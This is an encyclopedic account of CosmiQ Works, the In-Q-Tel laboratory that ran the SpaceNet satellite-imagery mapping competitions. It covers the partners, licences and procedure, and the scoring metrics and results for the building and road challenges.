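# CosmiQ Works and the SpaceNet satellite-imagery challenges

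## The laboratory, its partners and how a challenge was run

CosmiQ Works was a small research laboratory inside In-Q-Tel, a non-profit firm that invests in technology companies on behalf of US intelligence agencies. From 2016 to March 2021 the laboratory ran SpaceNet, a partnership that published labelled satellite images for anyone to download and paid prizes for software that could draw maps from them. SpaceNet held seven numbered competitions in those years, five on buildings and two on roads, and two more after the laboratory left.

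The CIA set up In-Q-Tel, now known as IQT, in 1999. IQT's *Our history* describes the firm as an independent investor, neither a government body nor part of the CIA, that helps start-ups adapt their products for government use. It typically invests $500,000 to $3 million when a company agrees to do development work, and $250,000 to $500,000 when it only buys shares. The firm took an early interest in mapping, and in 2003 it invested in Keyhole, whose three-dimensional globe became the basis of Google Earth, according to IQT's timeline.

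CosmiQ Works grew out of a market survey. In 2014 four In-Q-Tel employees, among them Tom Gillespie, Ryan Lewis and Todd Stavish, talked to almost all of the 50 or 60 companies then in commercial space. On a podcast from IQT (2021), Gillespie recalled that some of the group later stayed with the investment side, while others left to form CosmiQ Works to show government customers what they could do with the new commercial data. Lewis and Stavish had already announced an initiative of this kind, which would go beyond investing, in *The New Race for Space*, an article in In-Q-Tel's quarterly for winter 2015, but they did not yet use the laboratory's name.

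CosmiQ Works was founded in 2015, according to its own podcast; In-Q-Tel's timeline omits the founding. The date agrees with Potomac Officers Club's *Ryan Lewis*, a speaker biography that calls Lewis a co-founder. An event page of Harvard's Belfer Center also lists Stavish as a co-founder. Lisa Porter was the director by the spring of 2016, and Lewis held the post later.

### The shortage of labelled satellite images

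Software that recognises objects in pictures improved quickly in the 2010s, largely because researchers shared big collections of labelled photographs. The best known, ImageNet, held 14 million photographs in more than 20,000 categories. There was no equivalent open collection of satellite images. High-resolution imagery was sold commercially, and few people outside the industry could get it with accurate labels.

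Lewis told Kratos, a maker of satellite ground systems, in an early 2020 interview that the laboratory pursued open research because the team had watched ImageNet transform computer vision and wondered whether satellite mapping could have something similar. Free software was becoming plentiful, a change Lewis dated to November 2015, when Google released TensorFlow, its library for building neural networks. Good data with a usable licence was harder to find. In *SpaceNet Turns Four*, a history he wrote in August 2020, Lewis called the lack of such data the largest single barrier to building a mapping model.

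Models trained on everyday photographs carry over to satellite images only in part. Outlining every building in a city takes much more precision than deciding whether a photograph contains people. The number and size of the objects also differ. In *The SpaceNet Multi-Temporal Urban Development Challenge*, Van Etten and Hogan (2021) compared their satellite data with COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A COCO image has at most 50 labelled objects, while an image from the seventh SpaceNet challenge has about 4,600 buildings on average, or roughly 230 pixels for each building and the ground around it. Shadows and vegetation in the satellite images also change from month to month.

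The detail visible in an image of a building depends first on ground sample distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers. SpaceNet 1 used images at 0.5 m, SpaceNet 2 at 0.3 m and SpaceNet 7 at about 4 m. A house ten metres square fills about 1,100 pixels at 0.3 m, 400 at 0.5 m and six at 4 m. Lewis told Kratos that the step from 0.5 m to 0.3 m alone made a substantial difference to nearly identical models. The two challenges also covered different cities, so the comparison does not cleanly isolate the effect of resolution.

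The off-nadir angle is the angle between a satellite's line of sight and straight down. A satellite that can look sideways can photograph a place more often because it does not have to pass overhead, but at large angles buildings appear to lean and hide one another. Maxar announced in April 2018 that SpaceNet 4 would test the effect of this angle, since companies were planning satellite constellations that would revisit places more frequently.

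All these images record reflected sunlight, so they cannot show the ground at night or through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) can, because it sends out its own radio waves and forms an image from the echoes. SAR images look quite unlike photographs, which makes them harder to label and interpret. SpaceNet 6 was the first of the challenges to include SAR.

To turn these images into maps, most entrants began with segmentation, in which a model assigns every pixel to a class such as "building" or "not building". A further step turns each patch of building pixels into a building footprint, an outline stored as a polygon with map coordinates.

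### From informal project to non-profit company

SpaceNet launched on 25 August 2016, some months after its backers announced it at GEOINT, the US trade symposium for geospatial intelligence. The launch statement from DigitalGlobe (2016), then the leading seller of high-resolution satellite images, describes what each partner contributed. DigitalGlobe supplied images of Rio de Janeiro with 200,000 building footprints. Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosted the files as a free public dataset. NVIDIA, which makes the processors on which most neural networks run, offered its DIGITS training software. CosmiQ Works provided the research staff and managed the project.

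The partners said they expected to publish more than 60 million labelled images over time. According to Lewis, the working plan was for only one dataset and one competition, to see whether anybody was interested. SpaceNet 7 covered over ten times as much ground as any earlier challenge but contained only about 2,400 images, so the 60 million figure appears to have been far too optimistic, at least if "image" meant a full scene.

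The partners continued SpaceNet because enough people were interested. In 2018 they made it a non-profit limited liability company, with CosmiQ Works as its sole manager, because there were now too many partners for an informal arrangement. An advisory council with a seat for every partner designed the datasets and challenges. CosmiQ Works co-chaired the council with Maxar Technologies, the parent company that had absorbed DigitalGlobe.

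Capella Space, a start-up with its own radar satellites, joined SpaceNet in August 2019 to add SAR data (Capella Space, 2019). The other partners then were CosmiQ Works, Maxar, AWS and Intel's AI group. By August 2020 Intel and NVIDIA were no longer listed, and the eight partners included Planet, which operates a large fleet of small imaging satellites, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency that makes maps and analyses imagery for the military and the intelligence services. The eight also included Topcoder, the company whose website hosted the competitions, and the remote-sensing society of the engineering body IEEE.

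Some of these partners had other ties to In-Q-Tel. The NGA had been one of In-Q-Tel's government partners since 2001, when the agency had a different name, and In-Q-Tel had invested in Capella in 2017. CosmiQ Works also advised In-Q-Tel's investment team on space start-ups. These ties explain why an intelligence investor would pay for public research, though they do not make the datasets less open. In-Q-Tel's customers could use the results, and the companies it backed gained a showcase for their data.

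The laboratory left SpaceNet with little public warning. In early 2020 Lewis was aiming for two challenges a year, and that August he was still describing new types of data and a permanent scoreboard. Seven months later, chief data scientist Adam Van Etten announced in *SpaceNet Leaves its Current Orbit* that In-Q-Tel's research arm, IQT Labs, would give up the leadership of SpaceNet and absorb CosmiQ Works. He said the aim was to "focus resources on new initiatives", which he did not name. His list of achievements began with the claim that open challenges had proved their value to the US government, and he described road mapping and routing as directly useful for national security missions. The announcement reads as if the sponsor thought the project had proved its point, though anyone would present a budget decision the same way.

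Maxar took over SpaceNet and promised in its announcement to keep the existing data, tools and code available. It planned an eighth challenge for the second half of 2021.

### One competition from start to finish

The procedure settled into a routine over the years, and SpaceNet 7, the last challenge under CosmiQ Works, shows it in its mature form.

Each challenge began with the choice of a task. The council tried to make each one somewhat harder than the last, but not so much harder that it would produce nothing usable. In earlier challenges, entrants had to find buildings in single images, in several cities, at steep angles and with radar. In SpaceNet 7, they had to follow individual buildings through two years of monthly images and detect new construction.

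Planet then supplied 24 consecutive monthly mosaics for each of 101 locations on six continents, with each mosaic stitched together from several pictures to reduce cloud. According to IQT's *The SpaceNet 7 Multi-Temporal Urban Development Challenge*, the organisers picked many of the places because they were changing fast, and others because they overlapped with earlier challenges or were of geopolitical interest. After that, labellers spent seven months outlining buildings by hand. They gave each building an identifier that stayed the same from month to month, and marked the areas that cloud had spoiled.

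Where the 4 m images were too coarse to separate buildings, the labellers consulted sharper ones. The labels, which Van Etten and Hogan call "omniscient", therefore contain detail that a person could not recover from the images the entrants received.

Labelling was slow for other challenges too. According to *Behind the Scenes*, Maxar's account of the road data for SpaceNet 5, a training dataset usually takes three to six months. A team of 15 digitisers and expert analysts labelled the roads, using a written guide with examples of right and wrong labels. Maxar advises against asking labellers to record more than three to five kinds of feature at once.

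The organisers divided the 101 SpaceNet 7 locations into three groups. They published images and labels for 60 so that entrants could train models. They released only the images for another 20, and neither images nor labels for the last 21.

Starting with SpaceNet 4, CosmiQ Works released a baseline with the data, a working model built by the organisers. It showed that the task was feasible and gave newcomers something to modify. The SpaceNet 7 baseline adapted a building detector from one of the prize winners of SpaceNet 4, so entrants in 2020 could build on a winner's work from two years earlier. CosmiQ Works also wrote tutorials, and the partners gave out $25,000 in AWS computing credits for people without powerful machines.

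The competition ran on Topcoder from 8 September to 28 October 2020 and drew 311 registrants. That is more than the usual 50 to 250 competitors that Nick Weir, who managed the challenges, had given in an interview reported by ExecutiveBiz, but the figures may not be comparable because people can register without submitting an entry. Entrants uploaded their predictions for the 20 locations with hidden labels, and a public leaderboard ranked the scores.

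People who can submit repeatedly to a public leaderboard and see their score each time will, deliberately or not, adjust their models to the 20 locations it uses. The organisers therefore did not award prizes on the public ranking. They asked the top ten entrants to hand over their code in a Docker container, which bundles a program with all the software it needs to run. They retrained each model themselves to confirm that the code worked as claimed, then tested it on the 21 locations that no entrant had seen and based the final ranking only on those scores.

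The final test on hidden locations is a much stronger check than a leaderboard alone, and it makes the winning scores fairly credible as measures of performance in new places. However, a model that would have done well in the final test never reached it if it came eleventh on the public set. The hidden images and labels also came from the same satellites and labelling team as the training data, so the results give little evidence of how a model would perform on another company's images.

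On 2 December 2020 the organisers announced the SpaceNet 7 winners and paid out $50,000. First place earned $20,000, second $10,000, third $7,500, fourth $5,000 and fifth $2,500, and the best graduate and undergraduate entrants received $2,500 each. The six earlier challenges had awarded $300,000 in total, an average of $50,000 each. The top five entrants' code was then published on GitHub, and the laboratory's staff analysed where the models had succeeded and failed. They presented the results at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, which had included the challenge in its competition programme.

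### What the licences allow

By August 2020, Lewis wrote, the whole SpaceNet dataset was under the Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike 4.0 licence (CC BY-SA 4.0). Anyone may copy, alter and sell material under this licence if they credit the source and license any adapted version they share on the same terms. A company can therefore use the images in product development, which the licences of many academic datasets forbid. But if it distributes a corrected version of the building labels, it must let others reuse that version too. It is less clear whether a model trained on the data counts as an adaptation, because that depends on copyright law.

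The licence terms were not always uniform. An older SpaceNet catalogue lists some imagery under a licence that excludes commercial use, and the repository also hosts datasets from other organisations. The AWS registry lists the licence as "Various", so commercial users have to check the licence for each dataset.

The winning code was released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. A firm may modify the code, build it into a closed product and sell the result without publishing its changes, but it must keep the copyright notices and state which files it changed. The licence also grants rights to any patents the contributors hold on their own contributions, which removes a common reason for corporate lawyers to refuse outside code.

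### Other tools from the laboratory

CosmiQ Works also published a lot outside the competitions. Van Etten's *You Only Look Twice* (2018) introduced YOLT, a detector for small objects such as vehicles and aircraft. Satellite images are far too large for an ordinary detector to process at once, so YOLT cuts them into overlapping tiles, searches each tile with a fast neural network and merges the detections. The laboratory also studied how resolution and viewing angle affect a model's performance, and explained this work on its blog, The DownLinQ.

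Its most general tool was Solaris, a Python package that handles the routine work around a mapping model. One Solaris tutorial shows how to convert building footprints into training masks with separate layers for the building, its boundary, and the points where it nearly touches a neighbour. Several SpaceNet 7 competitors found masks of this type useful in crowded districts, where a plain mask merges adjacent houses into one. An episode of the laboratory's podcast, *Training_Data*, describes later additions to Solaris for preparing radar and optical images together and for chaining processing steps into a single pipeline.

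## Finding and tracking buildings

In the five building challenges, entrants received images and returned building footprints. The organisers compared these with reference footprints, which they treated as correct. The rule for scoring a single building stayed the same until SpaceNet 7.

### The building score

Van Etten, Lindenbaum and Bacastow (2018), in *SpaceNet*, adapted the score from the one ImageNet used for finding objects in photographs. It starts with intersection over union (IoU), the area that a predicted footprint A and a true footprint B share, divided by the area they cover together:

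$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}$$

A prediction counts as correct if its IoU with a true footprint is at least 0.5 and no other prediction has already been matched to that footprint. The scoring program matches pairs in descending order of IoU, so if five predictions are for the same house, the one with the highest IoU counts as correct and the other four count as false positives.

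The program then adds up correct predictions, false alarms and missed buildings over a whole city. Precision is the share of predictions that are right, recall is the share of true buildings found, and the F1 score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a city has 100 buildings and a model predicts 80, of which 60 are correct, the model's precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 is 0.67. When a challenge covered several cities, the final score was the unweighted average of the city scores.

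An IoU threshold of 0.5 is much harder to meet with large pixels. Suppose a predicted footprint is exactly the right size for a house ten metres square but sits one pixel to the side. With 0.5 m pixels, the two squares share 95 of the 105 square metres they cover, an IoU of 0.90. With 4 m pixels, they share 60 of 140, an IoU of 0.43, and the prediction fails. SpaceNet 7 used 4 m images and lowered the threshold to 0.25 for this reason. Even then, a prediction one pixel off both horizontally and vertically would score 0.22 and fail.

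The score also heavily penalizes models that merge neighbouring houses. If a model outlines three identical row houses as one block, the block has an IoU of 0.33 with each house. This counts as one false alarm and three missed buildings, although nearly every pixel is right.

### Rio de Janeiro and four more cities

SpaceNet 1 covered 2,544 square kilometres of Rio de Janeiro at 0.5 m resolution. DigitalGlobe's mapping team produced the building footprints with semi-automatic tools and corrected them by hand. The final set held 382,534 footprints, nearly twice the number announced at launch. Each street address in a row of houses counted as a separate building. The organisers cut the images into tiles 200 m across and assigned them at random, 60% for training and the rest for two rounds of testing.

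The winner, who competed as wleite, used a random forest, a method that combines the votes of many simple decision trees. It sorted the image into three classes, which a further step turned into polygons. This method scored 0.26, compared with 0.21 for CosmiQ Works' baseline, its YOLT detector. Every entry did poorly at separating the row houses in the crowded centre of Rio.

SpaceNet 2 moved to Las Vegas, Paris, Shanghai and Khartoum, with 0.3 m images and 302,701 buildings. One continuous strip of imagery covered each city, so sunlight and weather did not vary within a city. Labellers had to place each building corner to within five pixels, or 1.5 m, and a second expert checked every area.

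The best F1 rose to 0.69. The winner, XD_XD, averaged the output of three U-Nets. A U-Net is a neural network that shrinks an image to take in its wider context, then expands it back to full size while reusing the fine detail from the earlier steps. One worked on reduced images and another on full-size ones. The third also received layers from OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers edit, including roads, water and buildings. XD_XD found that these layers improved the score significantly, so the 0.69 partly reflects how well volunteers had already mapped the four cities.

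The winning entry scored 0.89 in Las Vegas, 0.75 in Paris, 0.60 in Shanghai and 0.54 in Khartoum. Van Etten and colleagues attributed the Las Vegas result partly to the city's many well-separated houses of similar size. Khartoum's buildings vary much more and stand out less from the ground. XD_XD also thought the Khartoum labels were poor, because labellers had grouped neighbouring buildings in some places and split them in others. A later method, in *Deep Learning Approach for Building Detection in Satellite Multispectral Imagery* (2018), had a similar spread, scoring 0.88 in Las Vegas and about 0.6 in Shanghai and Khartoum. The paper attributed the lower scores to smaller buildings in those two cities.

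The winning score rose from 0.26 to 0.69 between the two contests. Neural networks replaced random forests, but the images were also sharper, the labelling team had more experience, and the new cities were less dense than Rio. Van Etten and colleagues list better data and better algorithms as possible causes without ranking them. Their own baselines suggest that the data mattered most, because YOLT's score rose from 0.21 to 0.60, almost as much as the winning score. But CosmiQ Works may have improved YOLT between the contests, so some of its gain may also come from a better algorithm.

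These scores are also a poor guide to how well a model will work in a new city. When tiles are split at random, a test tile often lies next to a training tile and shows similar roofs in the same light. In *SpaceNet MVOI*, Weir, Lindenbaum and colleagues (2019) trained one model on Las Vegas and another on Atlanta, then tested each on both cities, after matching the brightness and colour channels of the two image sets. The Las Vegas model scored 0.62 on other Las Vegas tiles and 0.00 on Atlanta. The Atlanta model scored 0.68 on other Atlanta tiles and 0.01 on Las Vegas. However, the images came from different satellites with different resolutions, which may account for some of the drop.

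### Atlanta from 27 angles

The Atlanta images belonged to SpaceNet 4, which tested the effect of the off-nadir angle (how far from straight down the satellite is looking) because of its importance in disaster response. After Hurricane Maria, the first clear high-resolution public image of San Juan, Puerto Rico, was taken at 51.9° off-nadir, but public training data consisted almost entirely of overhead views.

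On 22 December 2009, a single satellite photographed the same 665 square kilometres of Atlanta 27 times in five minutes, at angles from 7.8° to 54° from vertical. Hardly anything on the ground changed in that time, so differences between the images come from the viewpoint. Labellers outlined 126,747 buildings on the most nearly overhead image, and the organisers used those footprints for all 27 views. At the larger angles, a roof appears well to one side of the building's base, so a model has to learn to shift its outline back to where the building stands.

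Weir and colleagues tested several networks. The best was TernausNet, a variant of the U-Net, which scored 0.62 at angles up to 25°, 0.43 between 25° and 40°, and 0.22 at 40° or more. They also trained it on one range of angles at a time, with these F1 scores:

| Angle of test images | Trained on all angles | Trained up to 25° | Trained on 25° to 40° | Trained on 40° or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
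| Up to 25° | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 25° to 40° | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| 40° or more | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

A model trained only on near-overhead images was almost useless on steeply angled ones. Training only on steeply angled images worked better on those images than training on everything, but the score was still poor, at 0.27.

Steep images are also blurrier. One pixel covered 0.46 m of ground in the most overhead view and 1.67 m in the steepest. To see whether this explained the decline, Weir and colleagues reduced every image to 1.67 m per pixel and trained and tested the network again. The scores were 0.59, 0.41 and 0.22, hardly different from before, so most of the decline must come from other effects of the angle, such as leaning buildings, hidden walls and shadow. This seems to conflict with Lewis's finding that sharper images helped, but his comparison mixed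 different cities. Blur probably lowers scores more where houses touch, as in Rio.

The direction of view also mattered. Images taken looking south showed buildings in heavy shadow, and models trained on north-looking images did particularly badly on them. All nine views at 40° or more looked north, so SpaceNet 4 did not test the harder south-looking views at those angles.

The winning entries did well on large buildings. According to Topcoder's *The Challenge Defined*, the best one found 90% of buildings larger than 105 square metres but only 20% of those smaller than 40. Trees that partly covered a building reduced detection only slightly. Two of the top five entrants added a second model to filter out false alarms, which probably improved their precision.

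The top five entries used different networks but produced very similar results. For more than 80% of the buildings, either all five succeeded or all five failed, and their false alarms were also similar. By that stage, another network design would probably have helped little, because the remaining errors seem to come from the images and labels.

### Radar over Rotterdam

Entrants in SpaceNet 6 had to extract building footprints from synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images. An aircraft carrying a Capella Space sensor recorded 120 square kilometres of Rotterdam at 0.5 m resolution in August 2019, as a stand-in for the satellites Capella planned to launch. The 48,000 footprints came from Dutch public records, which the organisers checked and corrected.

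Radar distorts tall buildings because the sensor looks sideways and places each echo according to its distance. The top of a tower is closer to the sensor than the base, so its echo returns first and appears closer to the aircraft's side of the image. This effect, called layover, makes the towers on Rotterdam's riverbank appear to jut into the water.

Entrants could train on both radar and optical images, but the test set contained only radar. The organisers had in mind a disaster under cloud, when older optical images exist but new ones can't be taken. For the baseline, Shermeyer, Hogan and colleagues (2020), in *SpaceNet 6*, trained a TernausNet on the optical images and then on radar. It scored 0.21, against 0.135 for a network trained only on radar. They also rotated the radar images so that layover always pointed the same way. Without rotation, the radar-only score was 0.12, but the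 margin of error was 0.03, so the benefit of rotation is uncertain.

The baseline found about a tenth of buildings of 100 square metres and about half of the largest ones. Recall rose with height up to roughly 20 m and then fell. Buildings over 30 m tall are mostly large, and their size alone would suggest a recall of at least 30%, but the baseline found fewer than 20% of them, likely because of layover.

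The winner, zbigniewwojna, scored 42.4 out of 100, or an F1 of 0.42. AWS's *Capella and SpaceNet deliver unique views of Earth with machine learning* reports that this was 74% above the baseline, which implies a baseline of about 0.24 on that test. Shermeyer's *SpaceNet 6*, a post on the release of the winning code, reports that all of the top five combined several networks and that four used versions of EfficientNet, a family of relatively small and fast networks. The winning entry was also the fastest, at 5.4 seconds per square kilometre on a machine with four graphics processors.

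The score of 0.42 was well below the 0.69 of SpaceNet 2, but the viewing angle may explain as much of the difficulty as the radar does. The sensor viewed Rotterdam from about 55° off-nadir, and the optical baseline for Atlanta scored only 0.22 at such steep angles, nearly the same as the radar baseline. All the data came from one city, so the contest could not show whether the methods work elsewhere.

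### Two years of monthly images

SpaceNet 7 added tracking over time, and its labellers followed 538,073 different buildings through monthly images. The median building covered 193 square metres, or 12 pixels at 4 m per pixel. Labellers copied each month's footprints onto the next image and changed them only when they were confident that a building had appeared or disappeared. They generally left out anything that showed up for a single month.

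An ordinary F1 score would reward a model for finding buildings in each image separately, even if it failed to match the same building across images. *The Multi-Temporal Urban Development SpaceNet Dataset* (Van Etten, Hogan and colleagues, 2021) therefore used the SpaceNet Change and Object Tracking (SCOT) metric, which has a tracking term and a change term. Calculating either term begins with pairing predicted and true footprints in each month, at an IoU of at least 0.25.

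The tracking term is an F1 score with a penalty for changing a building's identifier. Suppose a model calls a house number 31 in January and February, then number 44 from March onwards. The March match loses its credit. April's match counts again, because 44 is now the number most recently paired with the house. If tp is the number of matches, mm the number of such mismatches, fp the false alarms and fn the missed buildings, then:

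$$F_{\text{track}} = \frac{tp - mm}{tp + \frac{1}{2}(fp + fn)}$$

The change term is an F1 score for new buildings only, meaning footprints whose identifiers appear for the first time. The month must match exactly, so if a house appears in March and the model first detects it in April, that counts as a missed building in March and a false alarm in April. A model that returns the same map every month scores zero on this term.

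SCOT combines the two in a weighted harmonic mean, which gives tracking four times the weight of change:

$$F_{\text{SCOT}} = \frac{5 \, F_{\text{change}} \, F_{\text{track}}}{4 \, F_{\text{change}} + F_{\text{track}}}$$

The organisers calculated this for each location and averaged the results. Their baseline used a U-Net to find buildings in each month, then linked footprints that overlapped from one month to the next. It scored 0.40 for tracking, 0.06 for change and 0.17 overall. A newer network scored 0.18 overall, and giving the model five months of images at once left the score at 0.17.

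The lower IoU threshold makes these results hard to compare with earlier contests. Van Etten, in *SpaceNet 7 Results*, calculated that lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 more than doubled the winning model's recall, whereas the same change in SpaceNet 4 had raised recall by only 15%. He also found that, at a threshold of 0.5, the SpaceNet 7 winner detected about 55% of buildings eight pixels across, against roughly 10% in SpaceNet 4. He credited the detailed labels, which sharper images had helped to produce. But eight pixels span 32 m in SpaceNet 7 and 4 m in SpaceNet 4, and buildings the size of a warehouse are easier to recognise than those the size of a shed.

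The winner of SpaceNet 7, lxastro0, raised the overall score from 17 to 41 out of 100 with a single network, while the rest of the top four combined several. In-Q-Tel concluded that how entrants processed the networks' output mattered far more than which network they chose. Several entrants enlarged the images by a factor of three or four before looking for buildings.

The winning method merged the predictions from all the months into one map, located each building on that map, and then worked out when it had appeared. Clouds and changing shadows can make a building vanish from one month's prediction and return in the next. The baseline could give the building a new identifier each time it returned, and so report construction that never happened. The merged map gives each building one outline and one identifier for the whole period. However, the method uses later images to interpret earlier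 ones, so it suits a review of the past two years better than an alert about last month.

The change term still reached only 0.20, but its rise from 0.06 accounts for most of the improvement in SCOT. With the baseline's tracking score of 0.40, that rise alone would lift SCOT from about 0.19 to 0.33. The overall score of 0.41 implies a tracking score of roughly 0.56, and that gain in tracking alone would have lifted the baseline only to about 0.21. The model may have found many new buildings a month early or late, so a change score of 0.20 does not mean that it missed four out of five. Such errors would be tolerable for a planner counting a year's construction, but not for someone who needs to know what went up last month.

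## Mapping roads, travel times and flooded streets

A road, unlike a building outline, is useful only if it connects to other roads. Entrants in SpaceNet 3, 5 and 8 therefore had to return road networks that route-planning software could use, which required a new way of scoring.

### Scoring a road map by its routes

Researchers had usually scored road maps pixel by pixel, with the same F1 and IoU measures used for buildings. Van Etten and colleagues showed the problem with two imaginary predictions for the same streets. One has roads of the wrong width but no breaks, while the other has the right widths but a gap like those that overhanging trees often cause. The map with the gap gets an F1 of 0.95 and the connected one only 0.82, although a driver could use only the connected map. A more lenient F1, which accepts pixels close to a true road, still scores the broken map higher, at 0.96 to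 0.94.

Van Etten developed an alternative called Average Path Length Similarity (APLS), which compares the shortest routes on two maps. It treats each map as a graph, in which junctions and dead ends are nodes and the roads between them are edges:

$$p = \min\left(1, \frac{|d - t|}{t}\right), \qquad C = 1 - \text{average of } p$$

Here t is the length of the shortest route between two points on the true map, d is the length of the shortest route between the matching points on the predicted map, and p is the penalty for that route. The score C is 1 minus the average penalty over all routes.

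The calculation starts with control points at every junction and dead end, plus extra points along the roads so that no stretch between points exceeds 50 m. In the official rules, Topcoder's *SpaceNet 5 Challenge*, a 120 m road gets extra points at 40 m and 80 m. The scoring program moves, or "snaps", each control point to the nearest place on the predicted network if it is less than 4 m away. It then compares the shortest route between every pair of connected points with the matching route on the predicted network. If a point has no match, or no route joins the two matches, the pair gets the full penalty of 1.

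In one example, Van Etten and colleagues made a "predicted" map by deleting 30 edges from the true road network. One route is 948 m long on the true map and 1,027 m on the predicted one, so its penalty is 79/948, or about 0.08. Most of the network's 1,720 routes kept their length, but one node lost all its connections, and the formula gave the whole network a score of 0.81.

This calculation doesn't penalize a model for inventing roads, because every route is taken from the true map. The program then repeats it with control points from the predicted map, where points on invented roads have no true road to snap to. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two results. If a map scores 0.9 in one direction and 0.5 in the other, its APLS is 0.64.

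The effect of a gap on APLS depends heavily on its location. A straight 400 m road with a control point every 50 m has nine points and 36 routes between them. A gap of a few metres near the middle breaks 20 of the routes and lowers the APLS to 0.62, while the same gap near one end breaks eight and gives 0.88. A pixel score would hardly change in either case.

One drawback of APLS is that it is not differentiable, so a neural network cannot train on it directly. Training depends on calculating how a slight change in the output would change the score, but APLS can jump when a single pixel closes a gap. Entrants therefore had to train on pixel measures and repair the road connections afterwards.

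The number of routes grows roughly with the square of the number of control points. The calculation takes less than a millisecond for a 400 m tile, but a full calculation for a city is impractical. In *City-scale Road Extraction from Satellite Imagery*, Van Etten (2019) left out the extra points along roads and chose at most 500 control points at random, which lowered scores by about 3–6%.

The 4 m snapping distance makes the score sensitive to alignment. Labellers had to place each centre line within 2 m, so labelling error alone can use up half the tolerance. A map with every road 5 m out of place would score close to zero, though a driver could follow it easily. The SpaceNet rules treated every road as open in both directions, so a high score does not guarantee a legal route through one-way streets.

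An older measure, TOPO, compares the places a driver can reach within about 300 m of chosen starting points. It ignores longer connections and cannot account for travel time, and it can rank results differently from APLS. In Van Etten's tests, Paris and Khartoum both scored 0.64 on APLS, but Khartoum scored 0.54 on TOPO and Paris 0.44.

### SpaceNet 3: from pixels to a network

SpaceNet 3 reused the SpaceNet 2 images of Las Vegas, Paris, Shanghai and Khartoum and added 8,677 km of labelled roads. Labellers drew the centre line of each road and recorded its type, surface and number of lanes, and whether it was a bridge. They drew two lines for a highway with a physical barrier down the middle. Lines had to share a point where roads met, but not at an overpass, because a driver cannot turn from one road onto the other there.

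CosmiQ Works' baseline extracted road networks from images, and the leading entrants broadly followed its steps. The laboratory drew a strip 4 m wide along each labelled centre line and trained a segmentation model, such as a U-Net, to reproduce the strips. On a new image, the model estimates how likely each pixel is to be road. A threshold turns these estimates into a mask, and standard filters remove specks and fill small holes. Another program thins each strip to a one-pixel-wide line called the skeleton, and a final one converts the skeleton into a graph.

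The baseline scored 0.49. The top three entrants, albu, cannab and pfr, scored 0.6663, 0.6661 and 0.6660, so their order was close to chance. Albu, who combined several networks, came first of the three only in Khartoum. Cannab led in Paris by 0.04, and pfr led in Las Vegas and Shanghai. Even the seventh entrant scored 0.62, according to the results that SpaceNet (2018) published with the winning code.

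On one simple Las Vegas tile, albu's network scored 0.99. On a more complex tile it failed at a road divider, where a model has to keep two carriageways separate but still join them at the crossings. In Khartoum it traced the paved roads well but missed several dirt roads. The city has many narrow ones that are close in colour to the surrounding ground.

Much of the improvement on the baseline probably came from cleaning up the network's output. Van Etten (2019), in *City-Scale Road Extraction from Satellite Imagery v2*, measured the effect of each stage on a sample of test tiles. A simple U-Net without clean-up scored 0.56. Filtering the mask raised this to 0.66, and closing larger gaps between roads that pointed towards each other raised it to 0.72. A stronger network then raised the score to 0.77, and averaging four networks raised it to 0.78. In total, clean-up added 0.16 and the network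 changes added 0.06, which resembles the pattern in SpaceNet 7.

### Whole cities and travel times

Both of Van Etten's 2019 papers describe the CRESI (City-scale Road Extraction from Satellite Imagery) algorithm. A typical graphics processor of the time ran out of memory on images more than about 2,000 pixels, or 600 m, across. CRESI therefore processes a large image tile by tile, as YOLT does, and joins the road masks before it extracts the graph, so that roads crossing tile boundaries stay connected.

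Van Etten tested the first version on 608 km² of the SpaceNet 3 cities. It scored 0.73 when areas were weighted by how much road they contained, and 0.66 when each city counted equally, as in the contest. The second score is about level with those of the contest winners, or slightly better after adjusting for the simplified scoring, which lowers scores by 3–6%.

These test areas contained 9,065 km of road, more than the 8,677 km in the whole SpaceNet 3 dataset, so they very likely overlapped with the training tiles. Overlap would inflate the scores, but the effect may have been small, since the second version of CRESI scored 0.67 over the same areas and 0.68 on the separate SpaceNet test tiles.

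The second version also estimated travel times. Van Etten used guidelines from Oregon to give each labelled road a speed based on its type, number of lanes and surface. A paved motorway with three or more lanes got 65 mph, and a paved one-lane residential street got 25 mph. Unpaved roads got a quarter less than their paved equivalents. The network learned to assign road pixels to seven speed bands. CRESI calculates the travel time for a road by averaging the predicted speeds at several places along it and dividing the road's length by that average.

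When Van Etten replaced distance with travel time in APLS, the score over the large areas fell only from 0.67 to 0.64. On the 400 m test tiles it fell further, from 0.68 to 0.58, which he attributed mainly to the edges of the tiles. However, the "true" travel times came from the same speed table as CRESI's estimates, so the small loss shows that CRESI can recognise types of road. Nobody compared its estimates with the time real vehicles took.

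Van Etten also inferred from the score of 0.64 that travel times would be off by at most about a third. This is doubtful, because APLS combines timing errors on the routes CRESI found with full penalties for the routes it missed. CRESI could get the same score by timing most routes accurately and missing the rest.

CRESI processed about 280 km² an hour on one graphics processor. At that rate, four processors could map Puerto Rico in about eight hours, whereas volunteers needed more than two months after Hurricane Maria. The volunteers' map would be better, though, because CRESI often connected the wrong roads, or none, at overpasses and slip roads.

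Many earlier road models had learned from OpenStreetMap. To find out whether SpaceNet's labels were worth their cost, Van Etten trained the same algorithm on the same images twice, once with each set of labels. He then tested both models against both sets, with these APLS scores:

| Training labels | Tested against OpenStreetMap | Tested against SpaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| OpenStreetMap | 0.47 | 0.46 |
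| SpaceNet | 0.39 | 0.77 |

A model has an advantage when its training and test labels follow the same conventions, but this doesn't fully explain the results, because the OpenStreetMap model scored only 0.47 even on OpenStreetMap labels. Van Etten pointed to SpaceNet's more uniform labelling and better alignment with the images. In parts of Khartoum, OpenStreetMap lacked plainly visible roads, and elsewhere its lines ran through buildings. With a tolerance of 4 m, such offsets greatly lower the score. The results are good evidence for training models on carefully aligned labels, but they do not show that OpenStreetMap was a poor map for drivers.

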